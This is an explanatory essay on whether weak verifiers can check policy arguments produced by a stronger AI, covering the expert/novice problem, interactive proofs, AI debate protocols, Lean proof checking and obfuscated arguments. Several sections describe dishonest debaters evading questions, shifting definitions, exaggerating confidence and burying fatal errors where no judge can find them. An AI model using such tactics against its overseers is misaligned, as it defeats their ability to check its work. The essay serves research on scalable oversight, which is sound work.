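# Whether weak verifiers can audit superhuman policy arguments

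## Checking an argument that no human could have produced

A policy argument is a chain of data, assumptions and inferences that ends in a prediction of what a policy will do. Economists and civil servants have traditionally written such arguments, and their peers could redo the work if they doubted it. An AI system may one day write policy arguments that draw on more records, studies and calculations than any human team could handle. Nobody could then redo the work, and whoever had to act on the argument would be a weak verifier, meaning a person or machine that must accept or reject an argument it could not have produced. Plato's Socrates raised a similar problem when he asked whether a man who knows no medicine can tell a doctor from someone pretending to be one.

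AI systems already write policy research in bulk. The Autonomous Policy Evaluation project at the University of Zurich has used language models to produce 912 complete economics papers without human help, from the choice of question to the final draft. Li (2026) reports in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that papers from two leading economics journals beat them in 82.9% of head-to-head comparisons. AI systems compare better with humans on narrower tasks. According to the Marginal Revolution blog post *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists* (2026), the economist Serafin Grundl gave AI systems and human researchers the same causal inference problems, and both groups reached similar median estimates. Reviewers ranked the AI submissions above the human ones. The judges in both projects were themselves AI models, so the rankings are only as reliable as those models' judgments.

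### An invented example

Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system about a wage subsidy for workers under 25. The system returns an enormous analysis, which concludes that the subsidy will cost 5.2 billion a year and raise their employment by three percentage points within five years. An outsider can check some claims in the analysis much more thoroughly than others.

Part of the argument is arithmetic over household records. Suppose the country has 4 million people under 25, and the analysis puts 2.6 million of them in subsidised work at an average payment of 2,000 a year, for a total of 5.2 billion. Anyone can check the multiplication, and a programmer with access to the records can repeat the count. A checker can also use simple arithmetic to work out figures that a summary might leave out. A rise in employment of three percentage points would put 120,000 more of the 4 million in work,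 so the ministry would pay about 43,000 a year for each additional person in work.

The analysis also relies on estimates from past studies of how employers responded when young workers became cheaper. A verifier can look up whether the number in question appears in a study. Only a specialist can judge whether the study was any good, and whether a result from one country in a recession applies to another in a boom. The analysis also makes behavioural assumptions, for instance that employers will not replace 26-year-olds with 24-year-olds, or that few students will leave college early for a subsidised job. A verifier cannot check these against any record before the subsidy starts. The forecast of three percentage points depends on all the claims before it. After five years the ministry can measure employment, but it still won't know what employment would have been without the subsidy.

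### Finding an answer and checking one

Generation means finding an answer, and verification means checking an answer that someone else supplies. Computer scientists hold a verifier to two standards. Completeness means that the verifier accepts a true claim when someone argues it honestly. Soundness means that the verifier rejects a false claim, however cleverly someone argues it. A ministry could achieve completeness by approving every analysis, or soundness by rejecting every analysis, but achieving both is difficult. Suppose the subsidy would raise employment by one point and the AI system claims it would raise it by three. Soundness requires the ministry to reject that claim even if the system has chosen the argument most likely to be accepted. This is harder than catching honest mistakes, because those aren't deliberately placed where the reader is least likely to look.

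Verification can take far less work than generation. A hard Sudoku may take an hour to solve, but checking a completed grid only means looking at nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes, and making sure that nobody changed the printed digits. In September 2026 the programmer Stephen Weis used Anthropic's model Claude to factor RSA-896, a 270-digit number from an old code-breaking challenge. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 years' worth of work for a single graphics processor. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the two factors, which an ordinary laptop can multiply together in a fraction of a second. The verifier doesn't need to know where the answer came from. Scientific American reported that whoever factored RSA-260, another number from the challenge, gave very few details of the method, but anyone can still check the factors by division.

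Answers to these problems come with a short test that no wrong answer can pass, but many other problems have no such test. Showing a solution to a Sudoku proves that one exists, but nobody knows a comparably short test that works in general for proving that a very large grid has none. Policy arguments contain many negative claims like this. The wage-subsidy analysis depends on the claims that no important side effect is missing and that no better study contradicts the ones it cites, and there is nothing to show that would prove either.

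Checking can fail for decades even when every step of an argument is on the page. In 1985 the economist Jean Tirole, later a Nobel laureate, published a paper on asset bubbles that now has more than 2,000 citations. One of its propositions is false as stated. In the proof, Tirole infers from one quantity shrinking to zero that the interest rate settles at a particular level, but in one of the cases this does not follow. Two economists published the correction in May 2026. One of them, Toda, then gave the original paper to several AI models, and *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda 2026) describes the experiment. Every model at first judged the result correct or essentially correct. Once Toda pointed at the weak step, the best of them, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, agreed that the inference failed and, after several more prompts, built a valid counterexample different from the published one.

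The same model did better on a 1992 paper, finding the error from the first prompt, but a published correction had been available since 2023 and the model may have seen it in training. On the cleaner test, finding the step to check and deciding whether it held were separate tasks of unequal difficulty. Toda concludes that the models made the second task easier, but the human still had to do the first.

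The arithmetic layer is also less safe than it sounds. Brodeur and colleagues compared teams that tried to reproduce the results of published social-science papers. Teams led by AI reproduced only 37% of the papers, well below the other teams, and human teams with AI assistance detected fewer major errors than those without. Brodeur and colleagues submitted the study in 2025, and newer models would presumably do better. But the papers were written by humans for human readers, so they were probably easier to check than an argument no human could have produced.

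### The novice and the two experts

If the ministry cannot check the whole analysis, it might ask for a second opinion, which might disagree with the analysis. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson could be justified in trusting one expert over the other without becoming an expert.

Goldman calls a statement exoteric if a novice can establish its truth, and esoteric if it belongs to the field of expertise and the novice cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. In the subsidy case, the size of the published budget is exoteric, while the claim that a study has isolated the effect of wages from the effect of a recovering economy is esoteric. An esoteric statement can become exoteric over time. Goldman's example is a prediction that there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, which a novice cannot check now but anyone outside in Santa Fe could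 check on the day.

A novice can use a debate between experts to justify a belief in two ways. Direct argumentative justification means believing the conclusion because one has good reason to believe the premises and can see that they support it. Novices usually can't do this when the premises are esoteric. Indirect argumentative justification means inferring which expert knows more from how they argue. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never manages to, the novice has some evidence that the first knows more, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. Goldman warns that quickness and polish are poor signs of expertise, since a coached witness can have both.

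Argument is the first of five sources of evidence on Goldman's list:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's;
2. agreement from other experts;
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials;
4. the experts' interests and biases;
5. their track records.

Agreement is the one most likely to mislead when the experts are machines, and Goldman's probability argument explains why. The evidential weight of an endorsement is a ratio: how likely the adviser is to endorse the claim if it is true, divided by how likely the adviser is to endorse it if it is false. An adviser who endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones has a ratio of 4, enough to turn even odds into 4 to 1. A second adviser of the same quality whose errors are independent multiplies this by another 4, which gives 16 to 1. But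 the second factor has to take account of what the first adviser already said:

P(second endorses | first endorses, claim true) ÷ P(second endorses | first endorses, claim false)

If the second adviser is just as likely to agree with the first when the first is wrong as when it is right, this ratio is 1 and the odds stay at 4 to 1, even with a thousand such advisers. Copies of a single AI model come close to this case, and different models trained on much the same text may also come close.

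To illustrate how interests may bias experts, Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence, because even if novices can't judge a prediction when an expert makes it, they can check it without learning the field once the outcome is known.

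A weak verifier can therefore check either the argument or the arguer. Checking the argument means examining its premises and inferences until there are direct grounds to accept or reject the conclusion. Checking the arguer means judging whether the source's conclusions tend to be right, based on its performance in argument, supporters, credentials, interests or record. Debate protocols, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, use both methods, while the theorems on testing forecasters concern only the arguer's record.

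Goldman was writing about human experts, and philosophers dispute whether the comparison extends to AI. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, defend a limited version of it, in which an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, and may be both a scientific instrument and an expert. If they are right, a ministry can gather more evidence about an AI system than Goldman's juror could about a witness, because it can test the system on ten thousand questions with known answers, as it would calibrate an instrument. However, a good score on those questions may not carry over to the question the ministry cares about.

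### Whether novices can follow either route

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, divides the options the same way and argues that novices can do neither well. Judging the issue would require much of the expertise that novices lack by definition. Levy goes through Goldman's sources of evidence for judging the experts and finds that each one also needs expertise to apply. A practised debater can outshine an honest specialist. Only an insider can tell healthy agreement in a field from groupthink. Both sides of a lasting dispute have credentials and can accuse each other of bias. Track records are little help when the experts disagree about what happened. For example, researchers still dispute whether the 2008 recession raised or lowered mortality, even though deaths are among the easiest outcomes to count. Levy concludes that people use Goldman's criteria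 only to extend trust they already have, so those who start by trusting the wrong sources will come to trust more of them.

In *Experts*, Grundmann shares much of this pessimism. Grundmann argues that a quack can match a real expert in debate, and that track records help only in fields that make predictions outsiders can check, which Grundmann thinks excludes politics. Grundmann advises laypeople to follow the consensus among scientists. That advice doesn't help with an argument that no human could have produced, because no community of scientists will have worked through it.

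The experimental evidence is more favorable to novices, up to a point, because they do give weight to relevant qualifications. Güngör, Ballantyne and Celniker (2026), in *Politics matter more than credentials in laypeople’s judgments of expertise*, showed 498 people short biographies of fictional experts. A relevant degree or long experience raised trust by about half a standard deviation, while an Ivy League education or a large social-media following raised it by about a tenth. In a further experiment, 1,776 people judged a researcher on abortion whose opinions they sometimes knew, and those opinions affected their judgments more than twice as much as qualifications did. Participants trusted an engineer with little experience who agreed with them more than an experienced researcher with a medical degree who did not. Wage subsidies are less contentious than abortion, but they also divide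 left and right, so political agreement may sway judgments about them too.

Levy makes a strong case against citizens choosing between rival experts on television, but a weaker one against verification in general. Levy gives the reason in a footnote: deciding between two answers arguably takes less expertise than producing one, because the person deciding can build on whatever the experts agree about. Levy's examples leave open how wide this gap between generation and verification is for policy arguments, and whether a well-designed procedure can widen it, because nobody in them designed the dispute to be easy to judge.

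### Who the verifier is, and what counts as success

How well such an argument can be checked depends on who checks it. A citizen has a few minutes and probably sees only the conclusion. A legislator's staff may have weeks, access to the household records and the standing to demand further runs with different assumptions. A court can compel disclosure and hear each side challenge the other, but its usual tests suit human science. Goldman notes that American judges deciding whether to admit scientific testimony look to peer review and general acceptance in the field. A superhuman analysis might have neither. A weaker AI system can read every page and check the same step a hundred times, but it may miss the same errors as the stronger system, especially if the same company trained both on the same data.

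For all of them, success means a reliable verdict. The verifier should accept sound analyses and reject flawed ones, including those built to deceive, at known and tolerable rates. A reader who multiplies Weis's two factors can be certain that they are correct without learning how to find them. Feeling that one has understood an argument is no substitute for a reliable check, since economists presumably felt for four decades that they followed Tirole's flawed proof. A tester can measure reliability by giving the verifier arguments whose flaws are already known and counting the errors in each direction. A separate, democratic objection to rule by experts is that citizens should not have to live under verdicts they cannot follow, however reliable those verdicts are.

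## The case that a weak judge can check a far stronger arguer

Levy's novices watch experts argue however the experts choose. Computer scientists have spent four decades studying a different arrangement, in which the rules make lying a losing strategy. They have proved that, under the right rules, a verifier with modest computing power can check the claims of an arguer with unlimited computing power. These theorems are the main reason to think a ministry could audit an analysis it could not have written.

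### Interactive proofs

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985. In an interactive proof, a strong but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier of a claim, and the verifier can ask questions and toss coins. A blind taste test works similarly. Someone who can't tell Coke from Pepsi can test a friend who claims to, by pouring one or the other at random 50 times. A friend who is guessing has about one chance in a quadrillion of naming all 50 correctly.

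The standard mathematical example concerns graphs, which are networks of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. Suppose the prover claims that two graphs are not isomorphic. Like the claim that a large Sudoku grid has no solution, this has no obvious short proof. Two graphs with 50 points each have about 3 × 10^64 possible relabellings, and the prover claims that every one of them fails. The verifier can test the claim like this:

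1. The verifier tosses a coin in secret to choose one of the two graphs.
2. The verifier shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph that the shuffled copy came from.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong, and otherwise starts another round.

If the graphs are not isomorphic, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a strong enough prover can always work out which. A true claim therefore always passes, which is completeness. If the graphs are isomorphic, a shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so it contains no information about the coin toss. However powerful the prover is, it can only guess, and it survives k rounds with probability 1/2^k, or about one in a thousand after 10 rounds and one in a million after 20. A ministry would want the same kind of soundness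 from an audit, because it would not weaken as AI systems improved.

In 1992, Adi Shamir showed which problems this method can handle by proving the theorem IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of problems with interactive proofs in which the verifier's work grows polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially, however long it takes. The theorem means that if a computer with reasonable memory could answer a question, even if it took longer than the age of the universe, a strong prover can convince a weak verifier of the right answer in reasonable time and has almost no chance of convincing it of a wrong one. One such question is whether the first player can force a win in a game of Go with a limit on the number of moves.

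Shamir's method translates the computation into equations between polynomials. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a prover who lies about one will almost certainly fail a test at a random point. But the translation requires the exact rules of the computation, and nobody can write down the rules by which an experienced labour economist decides that a study is flawed. Theorists model such judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that can consult an oracle. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains the intuition. If a result depends on thousands of oracle answers and a single wrong one could overturn it, a verifier facing one untrusted prover has to check them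 all.

### Adding an opponent

A second prover who wants the first to lose can save the verifier most of that checking. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed training AI systems to play a game based on this principle. Two systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge, who is the weak verifier, picks as the winner the system that said the most useful true things. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting.

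"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two systems debating where a person should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The Alaska system objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the Bali system replies that an express service takes two weeks. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or Alaska's weather, because each system picks the point most damaging to the other. The debate therefore follows a single line of argument through a huge tree of possible ones. A system loses if it abandons its answer halfway and proposes Hawaii instead.

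The link with PSPACE comes from writing the game as a formula. Let H be the judge, a quick procedure that looks at a question q and the statements made about it and returns 1 if the first debater has won. If only the first debater speaks, it can win when

∃x: H(q, x) = 1,

that is, when some statement x would convince the judge. A completed Sudoku grid is a statement of this kind. If the opponent can reply, the first debater needs a statement that survives every reply:

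∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1.

Each further turn adds a "there is a statement" or "for every reply" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. With optimal play, the first debater wins exactly when the formula is true. The judge sees only one sequence of statements but can rely on it because a debater who had a better statement would have made it. An amateur judges a game between two Go masters in much the same way, by counting the score at the end.

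Debate therefore covers the same class of problems as interactive proofs, and unlike them it still works when the computation consults an oracle. But the judge has to rely on the debaters to expose each other's lies. Irving and colleagues note that the debaters must be roughly equal in strength, because a much stronger one could tell lies that the other cannot refute. Using the same model on both sides meets this requirement, at least at the start. The result also assumes optimal play, which is a larger assumption because no real system achieves it on open-ended questions.

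Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment, with a machine as the judge. The judge had to identify handwritten digits from six pixels, and it got 59.4% right when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name its false digit in advance, the honest debater won for 88.9% of images. Without that rule it won only 74.4% of the time, which is a good reason for a ministry to insist on exact figures before questioning starts. Experiments with people as judges came later.

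### One false record among a million

The wage-subsidy analysis contains a claim well suited to debate. Suppose one region has 1,048,576 (2^20) households with a subsidised worker. System A says the subsidy will pay these households a total of 2.1 billion a year, and System B disputes this. The judge can check the household records but doesn't have time to add up a million payments.

A splits the records into two halves by serial number and gives a subtotal for each, say 1.0 billion and 1.1 billion. The judge checks that the two add up to 2.1 billion, and B names the half it disputes. A then splits that half in two, gives new subtotals, and B chooses again. The dispute covers 524,288 records after one halving, 1,024 after ten and one after 20. A might now be claiming that a single household will receive 4,000. The judge opens the record, finds one worker entitled to 2,000, and rules against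 A. In total, the judge has checked 20 additions and read one record.

If A's total is false, at least one of its subtotals must be false too, so B can follow the false figures down to a single household. If A's total is true and A reports true subtotals, every record that B could lead the judge to will match A's figures. The claim about the single household is a leaf claim, meaning one the debaters reached by splitting larger claims and that is small enough for the judge to check directly. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to settle how many prime numbers there are below some enormous limit.

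An ordinary audit would sample records at random. If A had misreported one record, a sample of 1,000 would include it about one time in a thousand. Debate would expose it every time, provided that B can add up the records too. This also requires records that neither system can alter. Irving and colleagues compare debating without such records to debating how a coin landed when nobody ever reveals the coin.

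The ruling shows only that A's total is wrong. If B proposes another total, B must defend it in the same way. The game is also stricter than a ministry needs, since A loses for an error of 2,000 in a total of 2.1 billion. Letting A claim a range instead of an exact sum would help.

This settles the sum but not how employers will respond. The employment forecast rests on assumptions about firms' behaviour, which no household record can confirm. The debaters can split the forecast by firm size and then by industry, but each piece is another forecast, so they never reach a leaf claim that the judge can look up. The debaters can still check the arithmetic that follows from an assumption. If the ministry accepts that a 10% fall in wage costs raises youth employment by 4%, A and B can argue about whether the analysis applied that figure correctly to every firm. The ministry needs some other reason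 to accept the 4%.

Irving and colleagues write that narrowing a dispute down works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may fail when they don't. Simulations that involve chance, which economists often use to project a policy's effects, are a further problem. A dishonest debater can choose the random events so that each looks ordinary while the whole sequence is extremely improbable, as when a coin lands heads 60 times in a row. The opponent then has no single false step to point to. Fixing the random numbers in advance restores the guarantee in theory, but Irving and colleagues doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game.

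### Human judgement as an oracle

The 2018 theorem allows the debaters unlimited computing power, so the honest one might need an impossible amount of work to win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues removed this weakness with doubly-efficient debate, which limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge. They also model each request for a human opinion as a query to an oracle, and count how many queries the judge has to make.

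In the simplest version, system A carries out the whole analysis and writes down every step. Where a step calls for judgement, A writes down what it predicts a human would say. System B points to one step that it thinks A got wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question, and A wins if the step is right. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than the analysis itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of questions to humans stays the same however long the analysis is.

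This extends debate from arithmetic to the research literature. Brown-Cohen and colleagues imagine an AI reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, told to exclude any with a clear methodological flaw. A predicts that three quarters of human raters would find such a flaw in a particular study, and B disputes this. The raters then look at that one study, and A wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three quarters. A review of wage-subsidy studies could work the same way.

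The procedure establishes only what raters would say about a study, not whether the study is good. If labour economists share a mistaken belief, both debaters have to argue as though it were true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether their results hold when the oracle answers some questions wrongly.

Because human answers vary, the theorem also needs a condition on the analysis. Small errors in the predicted answers must not add up to a large error in the conclusion, so no single judgement can matter too much. In mathematical terms the analysis must be K-Lipschitz, which means roughly that

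change in the probability of the conclusion ≤ K × largest change in the probability of any answer.

If K is 2 and every prediction about the raters is accurate to within one percentage point, the probability of the final verdict moves by at most two points. The number of questions humans must answer grows with the square of K, so the method stops saving effort once K reaches about the square root of the number of steps, which is 1,000 for an argument of a million steps. In a fragile argument, K can be as large as the number of steps.

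A constant number of human judgements can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, resolving one disputed step takes about 20 million samples of human judgement even when K is 1. The protocol guarantees the honest side only a 60% chance of winning, although about 130 independent repetitions with a majority vote would raise that to 99%. Theorists seldom try to make such constants small, and a practical version would presumably need far fewer samples. But the theorem alone does not show that the procedure would be practical for a ministry.

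The most demanding requirement is the transcript, in which System A must write out an argument that a sufficiently patient person could check at every step. An AI might forecast hiring from patterns it absorbed from millions of documents without having any such argument available. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the paper, argues that because human judgement and the AI's reasoning are both computations, a translation into human-sized steps exists and is only polynomially longer, on a common assumption in computer science. The translation can still be impractically long. If it squares the length, a million steps become a trillion. The debaters could save work by expanding only the steps they dispute, but this allows obfuscated arguments, where both know that some step is false and neither can find it.

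Debate also needs an opponent who is honest, or at least wants to win by telling the truth. The companion post gives the example of Robert Moses, the New York official who drafted laws that used a few key phrases to give himself great personal power. The legislators who passed them had no equally skilled lawyer to point the phrases out.

Chen and colleagues show that a ministry can sometimes do without the opponent. If a computation is robust, meaning that its output stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change, a single prover is enough because the verifier can spot-check. In their most efficient protocol for this case, which is secure against provers with limited computing power, the number of oracle queries is proportional to one divided by that fraction. If 1% of the answers could be wrong without changing the result, the verifier needs about a hundred queries,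 up to a constant factor. Whether the regional subsidy bill exceeds 3 billion is probably a robust question, but its exact total is not, since changing any one payment changes it.

### How little the judge has to read

In a separate line of work, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits (ones and zeros) of the question and the debate that a judge must inspect to be sure of the right verdict when the honest debater plays well.

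Their basic protocol applies to any calculation by a circuit of logic gates, each of which turns two input bits into one output bit. The first debater writes down the output of every gate. The second names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. Naming one gate out of s takes log₂(s) bits, and the judge then reads three more, the gate's output and its two inputs, for a total of log₂(s) + 3. For a calculation with a billion gates, the judge reads about 33 bits. In the household example, A would write down all the subtotals at once and B would point to the faulty one, so the argument would take one round instead of 20.

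The main theorem extends this to every question that debate can decide, with the number of bits growing only with the logarithm of the question's length. It can't grow more slowly than that if the answer depends on the whole question. For a question a million bits long, the minimum is around 20 bits. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues give that figure for calculations of any complexity, but their own formula gives 43 bits for a calculation with a trillion gates, which is still less than the text of a six-letter word.

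The number of bits is a poor measure of a person's time, though. One bit might record whether a payment is above 2,000, and another whether a study has separated the effect of wages from the effect of a recovering economy, which could take a specialist a week to decide. The theorem again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The paper lists as open problems whether the logarithmic result holds with realistic debaters, or with queries about human values.

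### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians already rely on a very weak verifier to check very strong arguers. Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and their proofs, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules. The kernel can't discover proofs, but it applies the same rules however skilled the author is. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one new kernel checks Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. Most importantly for a weak verifier, nobody needs to read the proof once the theorem is stated correctly, because only the proof's existence matters (Langley, 2026, *We have proof automation now*).

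In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an internal model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that they fall into 372 groups and that the model had tried about 4,000 problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that a result took, on average, about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. Human referees would need far longer than that to read the resulting paper.

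About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean. None of the three papers that OpenAI has withdrawn because of a sign error had Lean code. This is only weak evidence for the optimists' case, since three papers picked at random would all have lacked code about one time in six.

People using a proof checker still have to decide whether the formal statement means what its author intended. Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line version in Lean looks right but is false, because it allows the numbers to be zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement. This slip would be noticed because nobody could prove the result. A slip that made the theorem easier than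 intended would be more dangerous, because the theorem could be proved and the proof would pass the check.

OpenAI's release shows how much the comparison matters. Around 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code have code that never states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed otherwise. One of these papers contains the model's claimed proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader who knew only that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily think the kernel had checked the proof of the conjecture.

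Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. The company Axiom has produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics. To understand the formal statement, a person would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them. Xena argues that the strongest evidence for the statement's correctness is that Axiom's system proved it. Axiom's system can also write the formal statement. Researchers supply a problem in ordinary language, and the model translates it into Lean before proving it, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026).

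The verifier also needs equipment. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The check went ahead on a machine Anthropic provided, with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A ministry might not want to borrow equipment from the company whose analysis it was checking.

Kernels can have faults too. De Moura, Lean's chief architect, writes that AI agents have proved very effective at finding vulnerabilities in software, including Lean's kernel. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can run their proofs through all of them. Anthropic's model Claude wrote one and proved it consistent, under close human supervision. The official kernel checked that proof, so the new kernel's guarantee depends partly on the old one. Another is a translation into a different programming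 language, because the same fault is unlikely to occur in both languages' compilers. Goldman's argument about advisers also applies to kernels, whose agreement is stronger evidence when their errors have different causes.

A ministry could ask for parts of the wage-subsidy analysis to be written in Lean. Lean's kernel could confirm that 1,048,576 payments add up to the stated total, and that a three-point rise in employment follows from a given set of equations for how firms hire. Officials would have to read the definitions closely, because "employment" might include anyone who works one hour a week, and "cost" might leave out the lost tax on jobs that the subsidy displaces. The theorem would assume the hiring equations, so the proof would pass even if those equations were wrong and gave the ministry a wrong forecast.

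## The case that flaws can be hidden where no one can find them

In the debate over household payments, System B wins because it can add up the records itself, so at every split it knows which half contains the false figure. Suppose B knew only that A's total was wrong, perhaps because the tax office had published a different one, and could not add up the parts. B would have to guess which half to dispute 20 times in a row. Its chance of reaching the one false record would be about one in a million, no better than picking a household at random.

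Two OpenAI researchers, Barnes and Christiano, ran into this problem when they had people debate in place of AI systems. Their *Debate update* (2020) reports that a dishonest debater can often produce an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can only tell the judge that there must be a mistake somewhere. Theorists already knew that perfect play in a debate might take an impossible amount of computation. Barnes and Christiano found that people arguing in ordinary language could bring this situation about, and that it looked much like honest debate.

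### The physics debates

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that began in 2019, in which two people who understood a physics problem well stood in for powerful AI systems. One argued honestly for the right answer, while the other argued for a clearly worse one. A judge who knew less physics had up to ten minutes to read the debate and choose between the two answers. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts.

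The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time, because a method for training AI systems has to give honesty a clear and systematic advantage. The first debates, held in free text, fell short. Crowdworkers rushed through the transcripts, but even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate and could question the debaters did not reliably do well. To find careful readers who were not physicists, Barnes and Christiano later chose judges who answered five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong.

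The researchers then looked for the tricks dishonest debaters were using and changed the rules to stop them. The first trick was evasion. One debater, asked an awkward question about ice of uneven density, pretended not to understand it and asked a different question. The researchers replaced free text with rounds in which each side makes a few short claims and objects to the other's. Each new round concerns a single disputed claim, and whoever wins the last and narrowest round wins the debate. In a later version, debaters give up a small part of their score to choose which claim comes next. An honest debater who knows where the flaw is can recover those points, but one who is only stalling cannot.

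Short claims made ambiguity worse. One debater argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the tub overflow. If it includes the air, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but it doesn't displace more. The debater used whichever meaning suited the challenge. The remedy was cross-examination, in which the opponent questions a copy of the debater saved when it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent is challenging, so it can't adjust its definition to fit. Nobody can copy a human debater, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answered instead. A ministry could use cross-examination in the same way to establish what an AI system means by "employed".

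A debater can also mislead with claims that are all true but together suggest something false. The new rules let the opponent dispute whether the claims support the answer. Another change penalizes exaggerated confidence. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever gave the truth the higher probability, the exaggerator wins 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score debaters by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. The exaggerator then gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater when the claim is true and loses about 5.3 when it is false, for an average loss of about 0.09.

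None of these changes stopped obfuscated arguments. The rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it. This gave up soundness, because a debater could win with an argument too big for either side to understand. The opposite rule would give up completeness, because anyone could defeat a long argument by insisting that it had a flaw somewhere. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes explained that the worry had always been about completeness, because a judge can stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. It is hard to do this without also rejecting honest arguments.

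The evidence for this is thinner than its influence suggests. Barnes told the podcaster Filan in 2021 that the team had not "robustly experimentally shown" that debaters can produce such arguments. The team had written a number of them, reviewed them and concluded that with practice a person could become good at making them. Nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a new protocol to limit the problem, makes the stronger claim that obfuscation "emerged naturally" in the experiments.

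### The factors of RSA-2048

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from the same code-breaking challenge as RSA-896. The debaters disagree about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. It does, and mathematicians can show this with quick tests that don't reveal the factors.

The honest debater reports the result of such a test and defends the test with a proof in two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test never mistakes a prime for a product. The dishonest debater picks a number X such that a factor seems about as likely to be below X as above it, and makes two claims:

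1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater can't tell which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, after about a thousand answers, but neither debater knows how to factor the number. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater cuts the range into many intervals and claims that each contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, so with a million intervals, a random check has at most a two-in-a-million chance of finding a false one.

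The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint by saying that the proof about the test must contain a mistake that is impossible to locate. If the judge follows either argument down to a small step, one debater says the step is correct and the other says it is probably correct but might not be.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate. Finding a mistake in the proof would be much easier than factoring a 617-digit number, and the honest debater may be able to explain this to the judge. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that the proof has none, while failure to find a factor would be no evidence. A judge could also refuse to hear any argument where the opponent's failure to find a flaw would be no evidence. The physics arguments worried them more because they lacked such an obvious warning sign.

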